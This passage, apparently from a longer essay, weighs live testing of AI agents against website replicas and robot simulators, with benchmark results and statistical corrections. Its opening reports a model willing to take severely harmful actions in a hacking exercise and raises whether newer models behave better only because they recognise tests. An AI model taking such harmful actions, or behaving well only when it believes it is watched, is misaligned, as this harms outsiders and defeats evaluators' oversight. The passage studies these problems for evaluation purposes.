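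A temporary full suspension therefore makes sense while a developer checks its monitoring. If the suspension became permanent, the developer would not see how its agents behave on the live web until customers used them there, and the agents could still harm outsiders.

Replacing real-world tests with simulations would make it harder to find out whether newer models are safer. In a simulated version of the hacking exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 were willing to do so roughly 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, and this time they were right. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of their training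 or because they recognise that they are being tested. The simulated results can't settle that disagreement, and repeating the exercise on the open internet would put outsiders at risk again.

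## Whether replicas, recordings and simulators can replace live systems

An agent working on a copy of a police website can't send the police a false tip. The evaluator can also reset the copy, read its database and run fifty agents on it at once, so she would have little reason to use the live site if both gave the same results.

Whether a replica, recording or simulator can replace a live system depends on its fidelity, which has three parts. The copy should look like the original to the agent. The same action should have the same consequence in both. Agents that do better on the copy should also do better in real use.

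A replica can look like the live system without behaving like it or distinguishing good agents from bad ones. Suppose a replica of a hotel's booking page looks exactly like the original, but its calendar ignores clicks. An agent that handles calendars well and one that handles them badly will both fail. If the "Book" button accepts any dates, both will pass. In either case, the test won't show which agent is better.

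It is also hard to judge by eye whether a copy is realistic enough to test an agent. In *PolaRiS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested robot policies in simulated copies of real rooms. They concluded that missing shadows and small differences in lighting, which people would hardly notice, considerably changed how well the policies did.

### How each substitute works

The simplest substitute is a saved page. Mind2Web, a 2023 benchmark with 2,350 tasks, shows the agent stored pages from 137 websites and checks whether its next action matches the one a person took. If the agent tries a different route that would also have worked, the benchmark can't show it the pages that would follow, because nobody saved them. *WebRetriever* (2026) notes that it is hard to capture how agents explore with such tests.

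A recording of web traffic stores the messages that passed between a browser and a website, and replays the stored response whenever the browser sends the same request. Menus and animations can keep working, but a search for a word that nobody typed during the recording has no stored response.

Developers of self-driving cars do something similar with recordings of traffic. In the simplest version, the other cars follow their recorded paths whatever the driving software does, so they don't brake if it pulls out in front of them. In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared this method with a more resource-intensive simulation in which other road users react. On one measure, whether the self-driving car came within a second of a collision, the correlation between the two methods at intersections was only about 0.43.

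Hand-built websites can respond to actions in any order. To avoid CAPTCHAs and changing content, *WebArena* (2023) runs on the evaluator's own machines, using data from real websites and the open-source software behind many real shops, forums and other sites. REAL (2025) imitates 11 particular websites, including Amazon (as "Omnizon") and Uber (as "Udriver"). A program checks the final state, and a language model grades open-ended answers, according to *Evolutionary Perspectives on the Evaluation of LLM-Based AI Agents* (2025). The agent starts out logged in, so REAL can't test signing in. Udriver has no real drivers, so no driver cancels when the agent enters the wrong pickup point.

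Coding agents can now build replica websites much faster than people, but they omit whatever their instructions and checks don't cover. A language model that simulates a service, as in StableToolBench, can respond to every request, but its responses may not reflect what the agent being tested did a minute earlier.

Robot simulators use a physics program to calculate how objects move and touch, and another program to draw what the robot's cameras would see. They work best with rigid objects. A real robot can fold a towel or squash a sponge, but Jain and colleagues say that soft objects and complicated contact remain difficult to simulate. Some newer simulators replace the physics program with a video model, which generates the next camera images from the robot's movements. These images can contain physical errors, such as a cup disappearing on its way to the table.

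### How WebHarbor copied 153 websites

*WebHarbor*, from November 2026, shows that copies of websites need a lot of checking even when coding agents write them. Its 57 contributors spent about five months building 153 websites with 3,518 tasks. The websites include all those in WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web.

Nobody could copy all of Amazon, so the contributors started with tasks and built only what those tasks required, plus some surrounding content. A shopping task, for example, needs similar products that don't quite fit alongside the right one, because otherwise the agent could succeed by picking the only product on the page. A coding agent explores the real website, builds a local version with its own database, and then attempts the tasks. When it reaches a missing page or a form that doesn't save anything, it adds what is missing, resets the site and restarts the task.

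Coding agents overlooked many faults in their own work. In a pilot of 26 websites, 13 had visual defects or faulty images, such as photographs that didn't match the product descriptions. Fourteen had broken or shallow interactions, such as buttons that did nothing. Human reviewers therefore compare every copy with the original and carry out each task from start to finish. Each website goes through two or three rounds of review on average, and each round takes one or two hours. For all 153 sites, that is about 300 to 900 hours.

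The finished copies reset in about seven seconds. About 32% of the tasks require logging in, and 36% change data the site stores, such as a booking or an address. Live benchmarks rarely include such tasks. The copies still use static stand-ins for interactive maps and live price displays, and they don't personalise pages or block visitors.

### The same agents on live and copied sites

The WebHarbor team compared four agents' scores on live WebVoyager with their scores on copies of the same sites to test whether the copies rank agents correctly.

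| Agent | Live websites | Copies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard-4B | 74.1% | 78.5% | +4.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.4% | 76.4% | +10.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 55.9% | 74.7% | +18.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 52.6% | 62.8% | +10.2 |

The four agents rank in the same order in both columns. Two unrelated rankings of four agents would match by chance one time in 24, so this is evidence that the rankings are related, though from very few agents. The gaps between their scores are much less reliable. Qwen3-VL-235B leads GPT-5.1 by 10.5 points on the live sites but by less than two on the copies.

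The team says agents scored higher on the copies because the copies have no outdated content and no runs are blocked. But the copies may also be easier to use. The paper uses the same live score for Qwen3-VL-4B in another comparison, which leaves out runs spoiled by CAPTCHAs. If this comparison leaves them out too, blocking can't explain that agent's ten-point gain on the copies.

The team also trained a small agent, WebHarbor-4B, entirely on replicas of websites. It had the same starting point as OpenWebRL-4B, which Yang and colleagues had trained on live websites. Both agents then attempted two live benchmarks and two sets of tasks on replicas.

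| Small agent | WebVoyager (live) | Online-Mind2Web (live) | WebHarbor test set (copies) | WebArena (copies) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared starting point | 60.2% | 47.0% | 29.1% | 26.1% |
| Trained on live sites | 74.1% | 67.0% | 19.7% | 20.4% |
| Trained on copies | 81.2% | 70.4% | 30.0% | 28.8% |

WebHarbor-4B's live scores suggest that the copies respond enough like real websites for an agent to learn useful habits from them, since WebHarbor-4B's training included none of WebVoyager's 15 sites. But the live scores for the other two agents come from Yang and colleagues' earlier runs, so the websites may have changed before WebHarbor-4B was tested.

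The middle row is harder to explain, because training on live websites greatly improved the agent's live scores but lowered its scores on both sets of copies. The copies may have ranked it wrongly, although all four agents in the first comparison kept their order. Or the copies may have exposed a weakness that the live benchmarks don't test. Only 139 of Online-Mind2Web's 300 tasks gave valid results for all three small agents, and 128 of those involved looking up information. An agent could become better at finding facts and worse at managing accounts without the decline showing in its live score. The grading also differed, with language models judging the live runs and programs checking the runs on the copies. Running identical tasks on both kinds of site with the same grader would help settle the question.

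The WebHarbor test set is becoming too easy for the best models. GPT-6 Astra passed 83.0% or 86.7% of the 306 tasks, depending on the scaffold, when programmed checks graded the results. When an agent graded them instead, both figures were above 95%.

### The argument for live testing

Many researchers prefer live websites despite the trouble they cause. *WebCoach* (2025), a paper on giving web agents a memory, chose them because users face changing content, login pages and redesigned screens. The argument for live testing can be set out in four steps:

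1. Evaluators want to predict how agents will perform in real use.
2. Real use includes changes, interruptions and responses that nobody foresaw.
3. Copies leave these out.
4. Therefore, only live tests can predict performance in real use.

The first premise fits a buyer better than a developer who wants to know what to repair, because a live failure may come partly from the website, as *Get In, Decide, Prove* points out. The second is plainly true. The third was a fair criticism of WebArena, but evaluators have since added back many of the missing difficulties.

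### Putting interruptions and redesigns into a copy

Kara and colleagues showed that an evaluator can add network faults to existing replicas. *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) builds disturbances into the websites themselves. One AI agent plans a task, a second builds a website for it, and a third adds pop-up advertisements, cookie notices and delays. A fourth follows the intended solution in a real browser, and the task stays in the benchmark only if that solution works within 50 actions. Of 1,260 tasks, 934 passed. Nobody has to annotate the tasks by hand, and each website is a set of files that opens in a browser without a server.

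*WebForge* also controls difficulty. Its planner sets seven features of each task, such as how many pages the agent must visit and how much reasoning it needs, to one of three levels. Gemini 3 Pro completed 86% of the easiest tasks and 58% of the hardest, while GPT-5 Mini fell from 82% to 29%. The two models therefore score similarly on easy tasks but differ greatly on hard ones, a comparison that is difficult to arrange on websites the evaluator doesn't control. But the websites are invented, so their responses can't be checked against an original, and the main experiments rank models only on these sites.

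*TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) tests the effect of website redesigns using an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each built in six designs, most of them from different periods of the web's history. For example, the older encyclopedia pages have no table of contents, and one modern version of the shop has pop-up advertisements. The articles, products and 231 goals stay the same across designs, so any difference in score comes from the design.

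The model Qwen3-VL 8B scored between 2.6% and 21.4%, depending on the design, when it worked from screenshots with labelled buttons. When it read the page code instead, its scores ranged only from 20.4% to 27.8%. Training on only the oldest design made another small model fragile. It scored 23.0% on that design but 9.7% on a modern one. People scored about 97% on every design.

A live test could hardly have produced this result, because the evaluator would have had to wait years for the redesigns, and the content would have changed along with the design. However, *TIMEWARP* tests models on old designs, and next year's may be unlike any of them. It also covers only small open models, and stronger ones may perform better.

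The third premise is therefore too broad. Copies can include change and interruption, and *StressWeb* (2026) is another benchmark that adds them in a repeatable way. But copies still leave out whatever their designers didn't think to add, such as an office craze for tungsten cubes. Akkil and colleagues list several technical features that are common on real websites but often missing from simulated ones, including pages embedded inside other pages and graphics drawn outside the normal page structure.

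The conclusion doesn't follow even with a narrower third premise. A copy can leave out a lot and still predict which agent is better, as long as the omissions affect the agents about equally. Evaluators can measure whether the effects are about equal, and robotics researchers have done this most often.

### How well robot simulators predict real results

Researchers run the same policies in a simulator and on real robots, then compare the scores. They often use Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line. Rank correlation compares only the order of the policies. A third measure, mean maximum rank violation, reflects how serious the ranking errors are. For each policy, it looks at the other policies that the simulator misranks relative to it and takes the largest difference in real performance. It then averages these differences across all policies.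 Ranking a bad policy above a good one therefore raises the result much more than swapping two nearly equal policies.

Jain and colleagues start with a two-to-five-minute video of a room. Software turns it into a three-dimensional scene, and a person adds objects and defines success, which takes less than 20 minutes of human work. Across six such scenes, the simulated results had an average correlation of 0.9 with real trials, and the lowest was 0.81. They also had a correlation of 0.98 with scores from RoboArena, the network of real-world comparisons. LIBERO, a widely used older simulator, was much worse at predicting real performance. Nearly all the policies scored between 90% and 95% in LIBERO, but they ranged from poor to good on real robots.

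These strong results depended on extra training on simulated images. Without it, the policies' scores were too unreliable to rank them accurately. Jain and colleagues trained each policy briefly on about 350 simulated demonstrations from other rooms. This makes the simulator scores a better guide to real performance, but the policy being tested is no longer quite the one that will control the real robot. Too much of this training lowered the correlation again.

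*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) simulates robot trials with a video model instead of a physics program. The model generated 4,186 runs by eight policies, starting from the first camera images of real RoboArena trials. The scores had a correlation of 0.989 with RoboArena's, and the work took about 100 hours on a single high-end AI chip. If the model makes an object disappear, the judge gives partial credit for what the robot had achieved by then, so that the policy isn't penalized for the model's error.

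Other results suggest caution about video models. *BWM* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.986 between one such model, Ctrl-World, and another simulator. When Jain and colleagues compared Ctrl-World with real robots, it clearly misranked the policies and, when the robot touched objects, often generated events that did not occur with the real robots. The two studies used different tasks, but agreement between two simulators is weak evidence that either matches reality.

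The developers of a simulator also have an interest in showing that it works. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), which proposes no simulator of its own, found lower figures. It compared three existing simulators with real trials, using five policies and nine tasks, in 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 real ones. The average rank correlations were 0.40 for SIMPLER, 0.575 for VLA-Arena and 0.70 for REALM. The real rankings were uncertain because each combination of policy, task and type of change had only five real runs, and this uncertainty would tend to lower the correlations.

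The averages hide large differences. VLA-Arena's ranking of the policies matched the real-robot ranking perfectly when the researchers reworded the instructions, but had no correlation with it when they changed the lighting or blurred the image. In VLA-Arena, moving the objects hurt the policies most, whereas on real robots unfamiliar objects did more harm. Someone using it to decide what to improve would have worked on the wrong problem. REALM, which ranked policies best, also came closest to matching real robots on which changes hurt the policies most.

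A simulator can rank policies correctly while giving the wrong success rates. In *DREAM* (2026), a reconstructed scene ranked three types of policy correctly on both tasks, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99, but its success rates were mostly 7 to 14 points too low. WebHarbor's success rates were too high, so an evaluator can't assume that copies are always easier than the original or always harder.

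These studies also cover few policies and few kinds of task, partly because checking a simulator requires the real trials it is supposed to replace. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) compared its rankings with real-world results on only one task, putting a carrot on a plate, because its developers thought a wider comparison would be very hard to do accurately.

### Many runs on the copy and a few on the real system

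An evaluator doesn't have to choose between the two. She can run a large number of tasks on a copy and a small random sample on both the copy and the live system. The sample shows how far off the copy is, and she corrects the large result by that amount:

estimated live score = copy's score on the large set + average of (live result − copy result) on the sample

Suppose an agent completes 76% of 1,000 tasks on the copy. On another 50 tasks, it completes 36 on the copy (72%) and 30 on the live site (60%). Subtracting this 12-point difference from 76% gives an estimated live score of 64%.

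*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to robots that pick up toy food and kitchen items. With 60 real objects and several hundred simulated ones, the method needed 20% to 25% fewer real trials to reach the same precision. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) used the same kind of correction for delicate robot tasks.

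The saving depends on how well the copy predicts individual results. This is harder than predicting averages, because a simulator can rank ten policies perfectly without being able to predict which objects a given policy will drop. In Badithela and colleagues' two successful experiments, the correlations between simulated and real results across individual objects or set-ups were 0.72 and 0.59. In a third, where the robot did well with almost every object, the correlation was about −0.05 and the simulator saved nothing.

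Luo and colleagues' version gives the copy less weight the worse it predicts. If there are far more copy runs than live ones, the number of live runs needed is approximately

live runs with the copy = (1 − r²) × live runs without it

where r is the correlation across individual tests. A correlation of 0.9 removes about 81% of the live runs, 0.6 removes 36%, and 0.3 removes only 9%. In one test of self-driving software, the correlation was 0.995. With 138 real drives through intersections and 781 additional simulated ones, Luo and colleagues measured the average distance to the nearest vehicle as precisely as they could have with 807 real drives. For a walking robot, the correlation was 0.07, and 400 extra simulations were worth practically nothing.

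### When to stop trusting the copy

An evaluator can correct for a large gap between the average scores, so the gap alone isn't enough reason to abandon a copy. It matters more whether the copy and the live site agree on individual tasks. The table shows two possible sets of results for the 50 paired tasks.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed on both | 28 | 25 |
| Passed on the live site only | 2 | 5 |
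| Passed on the copy only | 8 | 11 |
| Failed on both | 12 | 9 |
| Typical error using live runs alone | 6.9 points | 6.9 points |
| Typical error with the simple correction | 6.2 points | 7.9 points |
| Typical error with a weighted correction | 5.7 points | 6.6 points |

The copy is 12 points too generous in both cases. In the first it improves the estimate a little, but in the second the simple correction makes the estimate worse than if the evaluator had ignored the copy. The simple correction helps only if

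d − g² < p(1 − p)

where d is the share of tasks with different results on the copy and the live site, g is the gap between the two average scores, and p is the live success rate. This assumes that the copy runs are numerous enough to add almost no error of their own. With a live success rate of 60%, the limit is 0.24, so the evaluator should stop using the simple correction when the two disagree on more than about a quarter of tasks. At a success rate of 90%, the limit falls to 0.09, or about one task in eleven. As agents improve, a copy has to become more accurate to remain useful.

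Weighting avoids most of the damage, but a copy whose results have a correlation below about 0.3 with live results would save less than a tenth of the live runs. That saving would rarely justify the work of building the copy.

Part of the disagreement comes from chance variation between runs. To reduce this noise, Badithela and colleagues averaged 20 simulated runs from slightly different starting positions for each real run. A web evaluator could run each paired task several times on the copy, where runs take few resources.

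Choosing between two agents needs a different limit, because the copy might raise one agent's score more than the other's. WebHarbor's copies raised the four agents' scores by between 4.4 and 18.8 points, a spread of about 14 points. A lead smaller than that on the copies could disappear on the live sites, so the evaluator should test both agents there before choosing. The 14-point figure is only a rough guide because it comes from four agents.

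She should set these limits before looking at the results and allow for the small sample. With 50 pairs, the 12-point gap in the first case has a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 24 points. With 200 pairs, it would run from about 6 to 18. A small gap in a small sample doesn't establish that the copy is accurate. She also needs to repeat the live sample from time to time, because the live system keeps changing after the copy is made.

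The method estimates average performance, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't rule out rare, serious failures. An agent that sends one false police tip in 10,000 runs would probably look safe in a live sample of 50.

The live sample also has to be random, which is difficult on the web. If sites that refuse agents drop out of the sample, the correction applies only to sites that let them in. Purchases and bookings may drop out as well. The evaluator might find that scores on a copy are 12 points too high for information tasks, but still not know how far off they are for bookings.
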